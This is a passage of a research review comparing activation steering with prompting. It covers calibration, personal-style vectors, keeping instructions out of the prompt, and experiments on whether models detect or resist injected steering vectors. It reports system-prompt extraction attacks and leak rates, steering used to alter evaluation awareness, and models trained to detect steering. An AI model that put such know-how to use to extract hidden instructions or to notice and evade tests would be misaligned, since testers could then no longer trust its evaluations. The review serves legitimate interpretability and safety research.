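The model's output was coherent only for steering coefficients between −0.4 and 0.4. Within this range, the model chose the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, half of them typical of extraverts. The best vector moved the choices consistently from introverted to extraverted, but in jumps at unevenly spaced coefficients. Some jumps were inevitable because the model could choose only a whole number of extraverted statements, from 0 to 5. The vectors had little visible effect on open-ended answers.

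The effect on the list disappeared when the prompt described an extraverted character. The log-odds formula may explain why. If the description raises the log-odds to 8 and the coefficient can lower them by at most 2 before the text becomes incoherent, the model still gives the extraverted answer 99.8% of the time.

Steering every input with the same coefficient can also erase differences that should remain. Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, studied implications that vary in strength. "Some pets sleep in the sun" strongly suggests that not all of them do, while "the soup is warm" only weakly suggests that it isn't hot. Cho took activations from four models, shifted them toward readings like "not all", and measured which reading they resembled more. A uniform shift made such readings more common, but the rank correlation between the order of word pairs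 (such as some/all and warm/hot) before and after the shift was close to zero. Giving each pair one of five strengths raised the correlation to between 0.27 and 0.39. Cho shifted stored activations rather than those of a running model, so the experiment doesn't show what the models would have written.

### One vector that steers for four tasks

Using a coefficient to set how strongly a trait shows assumes that a larger coefficient produces more of the same trait. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, showed that this assumption can fail completely. He trained a single vector to steer for four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, each at its own coefficient. At each coefficient, the vector steered only for the matching task. In a second experiment, he trained two vectors that each steered well for their own task but, when added together,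 steered for an unrelated third task.

This is possible because the later layers don't have to respond in a straight line. Suppose a push of strength x reaches three units in an MLP, and the layer combines them as

max(0, x − 1) − 2 max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)

The output is 0 when x is 1, rises to 1 when x is 2, and returns to 0 when x is 3 or more. A behavior that depends on this output would appear only at strengths around 2. Other units could respond to other strengths.

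An obvious objection is that Hewitt trained the vector to behave this way, so it may not resemble the vectors people normally use. Hewitt replies that an average of activations or an SAE feature is no more natural than a trained vector, and that trained vectors usually steer better. He invites anyone who disagrees to define "natural" in a way that excludes his examples.

That reply is a stronger objection to a general theory of how models represent concepts than to the everyday use of a coefficient. An operator who makes a formality vector isn't looking for one that changes its function at higher strengths, and Braun and colleagues' sentiment vectors kept working in the same direction across the usable range. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but his experiments show that testing a vector at one strength can't establish what it does at another. This matters most for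 trained vectors, because training at a single strength doesn't constrain how the vector behaves at other strengths.

### Calibrating a coefficient

For a given vector, model and prompt, raising the steering coefficient usually strengthens the trait on average, as long as the output stays coherent. But doubling the coefficient rarely doubles the trait, and the same coefficient can have a different effect on another prompt.

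An operator can correct the uneven steps by measuring the trait at many coefficients and choosing settings from the resulting curve. In the example where the log-odds are −2 + α, probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% require coefficients of about −0.2, 1.2, 2.0, 2.8 and 4.2. An operator can also test many prompt wordings and keep a set whose scores are evenly spaced. Steering is better when the operator needs a strength between those that two wordings produce, or wants software to adjust the strength automatically. For three to five levels of a single familiar trait on a capable instruction-tuned model, degree words are easier to set up and less likely to damage the text.

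Calibration of either steering or prompting applies only to the conditions tested. With steering, the operator has to recalibrate after changing the model, layer, vector or system prompt. The operator should also read sample answers at every steering strength, because a trait score won't show invented facts or an unrelated behavior that appears only at that strength.

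## Targets that are easier to show than to describe

Personal style is the main test of the broader claim that steering does better than prompting when an operator has samples of the wanted behavior but no good description of it. Someone who has read a colleague's emails for years might recognize a new one without the signature, but would struggle to write instructions for producing it, since a description like "friendly but brief" fits thousands of people. AxBench can't test this claim because all its concepts start as English phrases.

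An operator can also use samples in a prompt, either by pasting them in or by including a description that a model has written from them. A fair test uses the same samples for the vector and both kinds of prompt.

### Making a vector from someone's writing

*Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Model* (2024) describes how to make a vector from the activations of sentences in the target style. Both that paper and its successor, *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), contrast sentences in that style with sentences in other styles. If the two groups also differ in subject, the vector captures that difference too.

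*Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces StyleVector, a method that pairs each text a user has written with a generic text on the same subject, written for the same task. For example, GPT-3.5 reads the abstract of a researcher's paper and writes its own title. Llama-2-7B-Chat then processes both titles, and the difference between its last-token activations for the two is one estimate of the researcher's style. Averaging these estimates over all of the user's past texts gives a difference-in-means vector, which the operator adds at one layer to every token of the new text. Layers from about the middle of the model onward worked best.

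A vector made this way may keep details that a description loses. Suppose a writer uses a fragment about once in four sentences and seldom uses commas. A description might include both habits but not how often they occur, and it will omit any habit nobody noticed. The vector is an average difference in activations, so it includes every habit that shifts them in a consistent direction. But habits that appear only in certain situations partly cancel out in the average, and a constant vector applies the remaining ones everywhere.

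The vector also captures whatever distinguishes the user's writing from GPT-3.5's, including features that most people share. If GPT-3.5 writes longer titles than almost everyone, nearly every user's vector will push toward shorter titles. Steering can improve the match with a user's text just by making the model sound less like a chatbot. Steering with another user's vector would show how much of the improvement is specific to the user.

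### Samples in the prompt

Zhang and colleagues tested StyleVector on LaMP and LongLaMP, two benchmarks of personalized writing. They compared it with a prompt containing two of the user's past texts, chosen for relevance to the task, and with a LoRA fine-tuned on the user's history. The scores below are ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the user's real text the model reproduced in the same order, with 1 being a perfect match.

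| Task | No personalization | Two past texts in the prompt | Fine-tuning | StyleVector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.206 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.206 |
| Writing on a topic | 0.130 | 0.126 | 0.130 | 0.136 |
| Reviews | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.136 | 0.145 |
| News headlines | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Scholarly titles | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.110 | 0.137 |
| Tweets | 0.251 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.283 |

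StyleVector did best on every task, though its lead on abstracts and headlines was negligible. But the vector used the user's whole history, while the prompt contained only two texts. On three tasks, adding those texts lowered the score below that of no personalization, so the prompt was a weak baseline.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, gave every method the same amount of data, five items from each user's history. They tested the methods on Llama-3-8B with data from 200 users. Their method, GLASS, adds two vectors at different layers. For the first, it converts the activations for the user's texts into sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, averages them, and turns the average back into a vector. Chen and colleagues argue that SAE features separate style from subject better than raw activations do. The second vector depends on the kind of request. GLASS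 groups similar past requests and, for each group, contrasts the user's real texts with texts the model writes after seeing other users' work.

GPT-5 also rated how personal the results were. Each cell gives the ROUGE-L score, then GPT-5's rating.

| Method | News headlines | Scholarly titles |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.131, 1.12 | 0.388, 1.13 |
| Five random samples in the prompt | 0.105, 1.16 | 0.138, 1.27 |
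| Five relevant samples in the prompt | 0.113, 1.29 | 0.194, 1.47 |
| StyleVector | 0.152, 1.95 | 0.394, 2.02 |
| GLASS | 0.164, 2.09 | 0.430, 2.16 |

Both steering methods beat both prompts by a wide margin on this task and on the two longer writing tasks. The prompt results look suspicious, however. Five examples of a researcher's titles should at least show a model what a title looks like, but adding five random ones cut the ROUGE-L score by almost two thirds. GPT-5 did rate the results slightly more personal. Perhaps the prompt's format led the model to keep writing after the title, which would lower ROUGE-L.

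StyleVector's improvement over no personalization also varied between the two experiments. On scholarly titles, it was 26% in Zhang and colleagues' test but only 1.5% in Chen and colleagues'. On headlines, Zhang and colleagues found a 3% improvement and Chen and colleagues found 16%. The experiments used different models and amounts of history, so the benefit in one is a poor guide to the benefit elsewhere.

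### A description written from the samples

*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026) compared steering with both kinds of prompt. The model had to rewrite a text in the style of an author's sample without changing the text's meaning.

The steering method A3S first has a model rewrite the sample with one aspect of its style reversed, for example by making figurative language literal. It makes four such rewrites each for figurative language, tone, perspective and structure. Subtracting the rewrites' activations from the sample's gives a vector for each aspect. A3S merges the four vectors, giving more weight to components that are large and consistent across aspects. Then, for each input, it searches for the largest coefficient that doesn't ruin the text.

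One rival prompt showed the model the author's sample and asked it to imitate the style. Three others used descriptions that a model wrote from the sample. The first description was general, the second covered register (the kind of language used in a particular situation), and the third covered the same aspects as A3S. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B on Reddit posts. LUAR and StyleCAV are neural networks that measure how close a text's style is to that of the author's sample. "Overlap" is the ROUGE-L score between the rewrite and the sample, so a high score suggests copying.

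| Method | LUAR | StyleCAV | Meaning kept | Overlap | Length relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample in the prompt | 0.770 | 0.737 | 0.607 | 0.411 | 14.3 |
| General description | 0.651 | 0.527 | 0.699 | 0.084 | 13.0 |
| Description of register | 0.653 | 0.533 | 0.796 | 0.074 | 25.6 |
| Description of aspects | 0.653 | 0.478 | 0.662 | 0.113 | 17.3 |
| StyleVector | 0.660 | 0.655 | 0.770 | 0.045 | 1.6 |
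| A3S | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.821 | 0.044 | 1.3 |

The prompt containing the sample got the best style scores, but largely by copying the author's words. Tran and colleagues reasonably discount those scores, since a model could score well by pasting in the sample and ignoring the text it was supposed to rewrite. But the copying shows only that this prompt failed. An operator could generate several rewrites and discard the ones that copy, and none of the baselines included this step.

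Steering also beat the three descriptions, slightly on LUAR and by a lot on StyleCAV. But the prompted rewrites averaged 13 to 26 times the length of the originals, so the model was hardly doing the task. An instruction about length might have helped.

The test on long texts is a fairer comparison because the lengths were much closer. With Qwen, A3S scored 0.674 on LUAR and 0.715 on StyleCAV, compared with 0.652 and 0.612 for the best descriptions. The description of register kept more of the meaning, scoring 0.926 to A3S's 0.863. With Llama-3.2-3B, A3S again scored higher on LUAR, 0.663 to 0.624, but led by only 0.002 on StyleCAV. Steering therefore had a modest advantage over descriptions written and followed by small models. A larger model might write a fuller description of the sample and follow it better.

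Tran and colleagues also asked people to judge the results, but only against TinyStyler, a small model trained to imitate writing styles. When people expressed a preference, they favored A3S 62% of the time. This suggests that readers can see the effect of steering, but it doesn't show that they would prefer steered text to text produced with a good prompt.

A3S also depends on descriptions, because the instructions for the rewrites name the aspect to change. The model often failed to change only that aspect. When the instruction was to change only vocabulary, GPT-4.1 judged vocabulary to be the aspect that changed most in 99% of rewrites. For structure, the figure was 26%, because reorganizing a text tends to change its tone and wording too. Structure was still one of the four aspects that worked best together, so a vector can be useful even when its label is a poor description of it.

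The aspect vectors shared a large component. Steering with this component alone scored 0.267 on StyleCAV in a development test. Adding the parts specific to each aspect raised the score to 0.339, while subtracting them lowered it to 0.153, so the specific parts carry information about the author's style. The shared component is harder to interpret, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge it may partly reflect the habits of the model that wrote the rewrites.

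### How many examples a vector needs

Someone who wants to imitate a person's style may have only a few samples, which may limit how strongly they can steer. When Bas and Novak steered toward a vegan persona, the trait peaked at a low coefficient if the vector came from few examples, and they could use higher coefficients if it came from more. They show these curves for only this behavior, so the pattern may not be general.

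Simple averaging could produce this pattern. Suppose each example gives a difference with a component of length 1 in the wanted direction and a random component of length 10 in other directions. Averaging n examples leaves the wanted component at 1 but shrinks the random one to about 10/√n.

| Examples | Wanted component | Random component | Length of the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 5.1 |
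| 25 | 1 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

At any coefficient, all three vectors push equally hard toward the trait. But the vector made from four examples pushes five times as hard in irrelevant directions as the one made from 100, so it ruins the text at a lower coefficient. This would also explain why Bas and Novak's vectors got shorter with more examples.

The more consistent the examples are, the fewer are needed. Turner and colleagues got striking results from a single pair of prompts, and Stolfo and colleagues found 20 requests enough to build vectors for particular words. A person's emails vary much more in subject and purpose. With five of them, the random component in this example would still be 4.5 times as large as the wanted one.

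The model can attend to whichever parts of an in-context example are relevant, because in-context examples don't go through this averaging. Each additional example also adds evidence about what the operator wants, though later ones add less. This should favor prompting when samples are scarce, but the prompts in the personal-style experiments worked too poorly to confirm it.

Steering has a clearer advantage when there are many samples, because the vector stays the same size while a prompt grows. Zhang and colleagues' vectors took up 0.01 megabytes per user, compared with 17 for a fine-tuned LoRA and 0.10 to 0.83 for the user's past texts. Few operators would choose steering to save less than a megabyte per user. Steering was faster than prompting on abstracts (15.6 seconds each versus 18.9) but slower on reviews (11.8 versus 8.2), and making the vector took another 12 to 27 seconds per user.

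### Steering with neurons instead of examples

An operator with no examples can steer with the vectors that the model's own MLP neurons add to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap tested this on open models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activated each neuron most, automatically written descriptions, and the words its vector makes more likely. The chosen neurons steered about as well as trained methods, but classifiers trained on labeled examples were usually better at detecting harmful text.

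This removes the need for labeled examples, but someone still has to know what to look for. It therefore suits an operator who can describe the target but has no samples of it, the reverse of the situation with personal style. An operator with samples could look for neurons that are unusually active on them, but activity alone can mislead. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, a passage about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automated description of what activates this neuron omits the name. Arad and colleagues found the same problem with SAE features, many of which respond to one thing and promote another.

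### Whether the target really lacks a description

A model may be able to describe a behavior that a person can't. In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) tested descriptions of only a few words, using the J-lens, which translates an activation into words the model is inclined to output. Makwana ran it in reverse on Qwen3-1.7B to turn words for a concept into a steering vector. This worked well for simple behaviors, such as writing in capitals. For complex behaviors that words didn't clearly represent, the vectors were unreliable and the model tended to hallucinate. But a few separate words are a very poor description, so these failures don't show that a full paragraph would fail too.

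Natural language autoencoders allow much longer descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models to translate activations into text and back. One model reads an activation and writes an explanation of it. The other sees only the explanation and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

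FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean activation, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. The trained pairs reached between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which suggests that their ordinary meaning carries the information. Readable text can therefore convey much of what an activation contains.

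These explanations can also reveal a pattern that nobody had described. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model had inferred from slight cues that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired English translations of the prompts with untranslated answers.

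Other results also suggest that descriptions lose information. The translation lost between 20% and 40% of the variance, and condensing an explanation to two or three sentences, about the length of most style instructions, substantially lowered the fraction of variance explained (FVE). The explanations were usually right about the general theme but contained many false details. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a specific historical source that the text never mentioned. Themes are probably enough to describe a cheerful tone, but an individual's style depends heavily on details.

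The FVE doesn't measure how much style the text preserves. If style accounts for 2% of the variance in the activations, a translation could lose all of it and still score 0.8. The lost variance could also have no effect on what the model writes. Measuring this for personal style would require translating a style vector into text and back, then testing whether the reconstructed vector still steers the model toward the same author's style.

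Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar with rhymes. Claude was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the explanation of its activation mentioned rabbits, carrots and habits. They changed these to mice, cheese and houses, reconstructed activations from both versions, and used the difference as a steering vector. Steering changed the rhyme about half the time, sometimes with strange results such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". In another test, they edited an explanation to say that the model would be penalized rather than rewarded for even numbers. Steering with the difference made Claude give more odd numbers, as the user had asked, and worked better than steering with a random vector.

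Steering vectors can be made from descriptions and prompts can include samples, which weakens the case for assigning hard-to-describe targets to steering. However, a description that can be turned into a vector may not work as a prompt, because the model that converts it is specially trained to turn text into activations and an ordinary model is not. Some vectors may also not have a single description, such as Hewitt's, which steers for four different tasks at four strengths.

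An operator can test whether a description of a person's writing style is missing something. A capable model writes a detailed style guide from half of the person's writing samples, and the operator makes a steering vector from the same half. Readers who know the person's writing then compare the text generated with each method to the other half, without knowing which method produced which text. Including text generated from a prompt that contains the samples would show whether steering adds anything that the samples can't supply as text.

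## Control that does not appear in the prompt

Unlike a system prompt, a steering vector adds no text for the model to read. Users therefore can't read it or get the model to quote it, and it takes up no room in the context, which is the text a model can take in at once. Researchers can also use a vector to change a model's internal state without changing the words the model reads.

### Instructions that users can't read

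System prompts often contain information an operator wants to keep private. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) lists the model's role, safety policies, output format and rules for using tools. It defines a leak as any unauthorized reconstruction of protected instructions from the model's answers, even if only the meaning matches.

An operator can tell the model not to reveal its instructions, but the model still has to read them, so it can copy them. Leaks are common. *Just Ask* (2026) reports extracting system prompts from all 41 models it tested. For most of them, it measured how well different extractions from the same model agreed. Agreement is good evidence that the prompt is real, although a model could also invent a similar prompt each time. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) states its main finding in its title and cites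 an earlier study that found 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions) vulnerable to extraction. Wu and colleagues, whose model often repeated its system prompt in their suppression tests, recommend that operators consider intervening on activations where secrecy matters.

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes System Vectors (SysVec), a method that replaces the text of a system prompt with vectors that encode the prompt's effect on behavior, and adds them at the model's middle layers. The paper groups SysVec with soft prompts, which are learned vectors that take the place of the prompt's words. Other defenses against prompt leaking keep the text and add defensive instructions or decoys to it, or check the model's answers for leaks.

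Replacing prompt text with steering vectors helps only if the vectors reproduce the text's effect. A tone is probably easy to reproduce, but a list of tools or a refund limit of $50 is harder, as Bas and Novak's poor results for public figures suggest. The simplest way to protect a password is to keep it out of the model's input.

Steering also doesn't keep a vector's meaning secret. If a vector makes a travel assistant favor one airline, customers can find out by asking about flights, or perhaps by asking the model directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) steered Claude models toward particular words and asked, "What are you thinking about?" Some of the models, most often Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, named the word or something close to it. Either answer would count as a leak under the definition that includes matches in meaning.

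### Room in the context

For every token in the context, a transformer stores two lists of numbers at each layer, called keys and values, so that later tokens can attend to it without recomputing them. Suppose a model has 32 layers, each list has 1,024 numbers, and each number takes two bytes. One token then needs about 0.13 megabytes. A 400-token system prompt needs about 52 megabytes, while a steering vector of 4,096 numbers needs about 0.008 megabytes.

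The token saving is proportionally large but seldom important, because software can share one stored copy of a system prompt among all conversations that begin with it, and 400 tokens are only 0.3% of a 128,000-token context.

The case for steering is stronger when the prompt contains many worked examples. If each example took 50 tokens, the 128 examples in Bigelow and colleagues' longest persona prompts would take up 6,400 tokens, most of an 8,000-token context. Replacing the examples with a vector would free that space, though steering isn't always faster, as Zhang and colleagues' style vectors show.

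### The same words with a different internal state

Steering has a clearer advantage in experiments on the effects of a model's internal state, because it can change activations without adding text to the prompt. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model uses its earlier activations when it explains an answer. Any prompt that activates a concept also adds text about it, so the researcher can't tell whether the text or the activations affected the explanation.

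Lindsey avoided this problem by writing one of Claude's replies himself. He answered an unrelated request with the single word "bread", then asked Claude in the next turn whether it had meant to say that. Claude said the word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation with a vector for bread added to the activations before the reply, and this time Claude said it had meant the word. The text was identical, so the difference must have come from the activations. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly.

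Safety testers use steering for a similar reason. Telling a model that it isn't being tested gives it a claim to consider, while a vector can change whether it recognizes the test without adding one. But even when the text stays the same, steering can change more than the intended property. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), steering made models more likely to remark that they were being tested, to varying degrees, and Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some combinations of layer and strength.

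These tests also usually assume that the model can't tell that someone has altered its activations. That assumption is open to experiment.

### Asking a model whether it has been steered

Lindsey's main method, concept injection, uses ordinary steering and asks the model about it. To make a vector for a word such as "bread", he took the activations for "Tell me about bread" just before the model's answer and subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. He then gave the model a prompt explaining that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He applied the vector from just before the question to the end of the answer.

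A successful answer had to be coherent, report an injected thought and name the right concept. It also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, because a model that has just written an irrelevant word can infer from its own text that something is wrong. In one trial with a vector for amphitheaters, for example, Claude denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer.

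Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models reported one. Claude often failed to report weak vectors, while strong ones made the injected concept dominate its answer. With a strong vector for vegetables, it wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

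Lindsey also tested whether the vectors simply made Claude more likely to say yes. On unrelated questions with the answer "no", the vectors did not make Claude answer "yes" more often. Random vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then Claude reported only 9 of 100. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals at a suitable strength, but the words Claude claimed to notice followed no pattern. Claude may therefore detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it.

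An operator who steers a product's model wouldn't tell it to look for injected thoughts. When Lindsey left out any explanation of injected thoughts and asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, steering raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of the 50 answers suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

### How the prompt changes detection

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed a fixed first exchange. They then switched the vector off, asked the model about an injection, and measured the probability that it would answer "yes". Any trace of the concept at that point had to come from the stored keys and values. The model couldn't infer the injection from its own words, because they were the same with and without steering.

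| What the model read before answering | No injection | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and a description of the method | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus a text on introspection | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The added text explained how information about earlier activations can reach later tokens, and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This text raised the probability of a correct "yes" far more than the probability of a false one.

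Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested other wordings. They averaged the rates of correct answers with and without an injection, so guessing would score 50%. The model scored 70% when the text on introspection came with an accurate description of the method, and 84% when the description falsely said that the researchers had retrained the model's weights. It also scored 84% when meaningless filler text preceded a vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient. The model's answers therefore depended on the injection, but they are poor evidence that it knew what the researchers had done. In Llama-3.3-70B, the text on introspection lowered the score from 75.2% to 37.9%.

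The injection was also easier to detect in the model's activations than in its answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, but the last few layers reduced it sharply. Asking a model whether it has been steered can therefore miss evidence that is present in its activations.

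### A circuit for saying no

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced a possible source of this behavior in Gemma 3 27B, using 500 concepts. Some features in the later layers, which the paper calls gates, push the model toward denying that a vector was injected. Other features, called evidence carriers, become active soon after the injection layer and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these carriers act on many of the same gates.

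Suppose the gates lower the log-odds of "yes" by 6 and the rest of the model raises them by 2. The total is −4, so the model answers "yes" 2% of the time. If the evidence carriers halve the gates' effect, the total becomes −1 and the model answers "yes" 27% of the time. This can happen even if the vector represents nothing like "yes." Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, which may explain why a model can report an injection and then name the wrong word.

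The ability to detect an injection appears to come from training after the base model stage. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo-3.1-32B, which has public versions from several stages of training, could not distinguish steered from unsteered trials after fine-tuning on sample answers. It could do so only after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers.

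Training also seems to teach models to deny having internal states. Removing the direction associated with refusal from Gemma raised its detection of injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model both reported the injection and named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. A low detection rate may therefore reflect a learned reluctance to say yes as well as a lack of information.

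### Explanations without introspection

A model could react to steering because the input seems odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this with added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. When the only choices were an injection or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma 3 27B reported many of the real injections and very rarely reported one on ordinary trials, much as Claude had. But they also classed the obsessive prompts as injections. When Singh and colleagues added altered text as a third choice, the models could not reliably tell it from altered activations.

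*Introspection or entropy?* proposes an even simpler explanation, based on 14 open models. Steering disturbs the model and makes it less certain of any yes-or-no answer, so its normally confident "no" about an injection sometimes becomes a "yes." The vector is still active and makes the word for its concept the most likely to come next, so the model names the concept correctly.

This would also explain why Lindsey's unrelated questions showed no increase in "yes" answers. Suppose steering halves the log-odds of "yes" on two questions. If one starts at −10, as a question about whether the Earth is flat might, its probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.7%, too little to show up in 100 trials. If the other starts at −2, its probability rises from 12% to 27%. Across the 14 models, steering moved the log-odds about as much on factual questions as on the question about injections, although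 individual models differed widely in both directions. None of the models was significantly more likely to say yes when the question named the injected concept than when it named an unrelated one.

Growing uncertainty can't explain the whole effect, however, because it can raise the probability of a "yes" only to 50%. To score 84%, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model must have answered yes with a probability of at least 68% after an injection and at most 32% without one. Their steering was also off when the model answered. But steering raised the probability of a wrong "yes" by up to 25.8 points on confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, so uncertainty probably explains part of the effect.

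Part of the disagreement is about what "introspection" means. The word is hard to define even in people, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues count a model's report as introspection only if it comes from a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They found that models can seem to introspect about their temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, without meeting this standard.

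In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran the main experiments on a wide range of models and reviewed a year of results. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. The paper leaves open whether the strongest models are different, since only the companies that own them can examine their activations.

These explanations don't mean that steering is invisible to the model. A tester who steers a model to act as if it were in real use wants to change only its belief about whether it is being tested. If the vector also makes the model less certain, or makes the situation seem odd to it, the test result may reflect those effects. Steering with unrelated vectors of the same strength helps separate these side effects from the intended change in belief.

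### Training a model to detect steering

Training can make detection much more reliable. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models to report whether a vector was present and name its concept. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. After training, no model reported an injected vector on ordinary inputs.

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Named the concept |
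|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

Their explanation compares the size of the push with the normal variation in activations:

signal-to-noise ratio = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

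Here Σ describes how much activations normally vary in each direction. If v has a length of 2 and activations along it have a standard deviation of 4, a coefficient of 1 moves the activation by half a standard deviation, which is easy to mistake for normal variation. A coefficient of 8 moves it by four standard deviations. Gemma 2 9B showed a similar threshold. It detected almost no injections below a coefficient of 1 and over 90% of them at 2.

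The trained models learned to recognize only some kinds of steering. Training used difference-in-means vectors, and Gemma also detected 91% of vectors taken from a classifier, which pointed in nearly the same direction. It detected only 1% of equally long vectors made by principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation. It reported no random vectors in this test, but the training data had included random vectors as examples to reject.

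Learning to detect steering also lowered the models' scores on a set of school math problems. Gemma's score fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, while the Qwen models lost less. These results show that a model can learn to detect steering, but they don't show that models in ordinary use do so.

Learning to detect steering didn't help the models resist it either. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them toward wrong answers to factual questions. After detection training, the vectors produced the intended wrong answer more often in every model, by 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points. Part of the increase may be misleading. Strong steering made some untrained models write nonsense, which doesn't count as the intended answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer clearly. At the highest strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen 32B's answers were incoherent.

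### Recovering in the middle of an answer

Some models resist steering after they have started to write. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them with SAE features for something unrelated. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability and steered it toward body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. A judge gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The vector was still active during the second attempt, which contained a stray reference to optics.

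When steered, Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted 7.4% of its answers and improved about half of those, for a recovery rate of 3.8%. The other four models, all smaller, stayed below 1%. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. Recovery was most common at intermediate steering strengths, since weak vectors left little to correct and strong ones produced repetition. The count includes only corrections that the model announced, so it misses answers that returned to the subject without saying so.

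The restart seems to be mostly a reaction to the text. When McKenzie and colleagues presented an off-topic opening to the unsteered model as its own writing, the model corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. In the same comparison, a steered model corrected itself only 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of those corrections succeeded.

Models tend to stay on a subject they have just been writing about, which could explain why a steered model's answers improve after a restart. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues gave the steered model an on-topic passage of the same length and let it continue. Its answers improved, but they improved 2.1 times as much after a real correction. McKenzie and colleagues also found 26 SAE features associated with self-correction. Switching these off lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off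 random features did not reduce restarts.

These vectors were deliberately irrelevant to the question, so a vector for a formal tone would probably trigger fewer restarts. But an ordinary instruction can make a model resist steering more often. Llama-3.3-70B's recovery rate rose to 14.8% when the prompt told it to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself drifting. An operator who combines steering with a system prompt should check that instructions about staying on topic don't weaken the vector's effect.

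## Base models and weak instruction followers

A base model isn't trained to follow instructions, so it continues an instruction like any other text. Given "Write a cheerful reply to this customer", it may write another task, as if continuing a list of exercises for trainees, instead of a reply.

Suppose the model writes a reply 40% of the time, and 90% of its replies are cheerful, so 36% of its outputs are cheerful replies. A vector for cheerfulness could make every reply cheerful, but this would raise the total only to 40%. The other 60% of outputs would still be lists of exercises, though more cheerful in tone.

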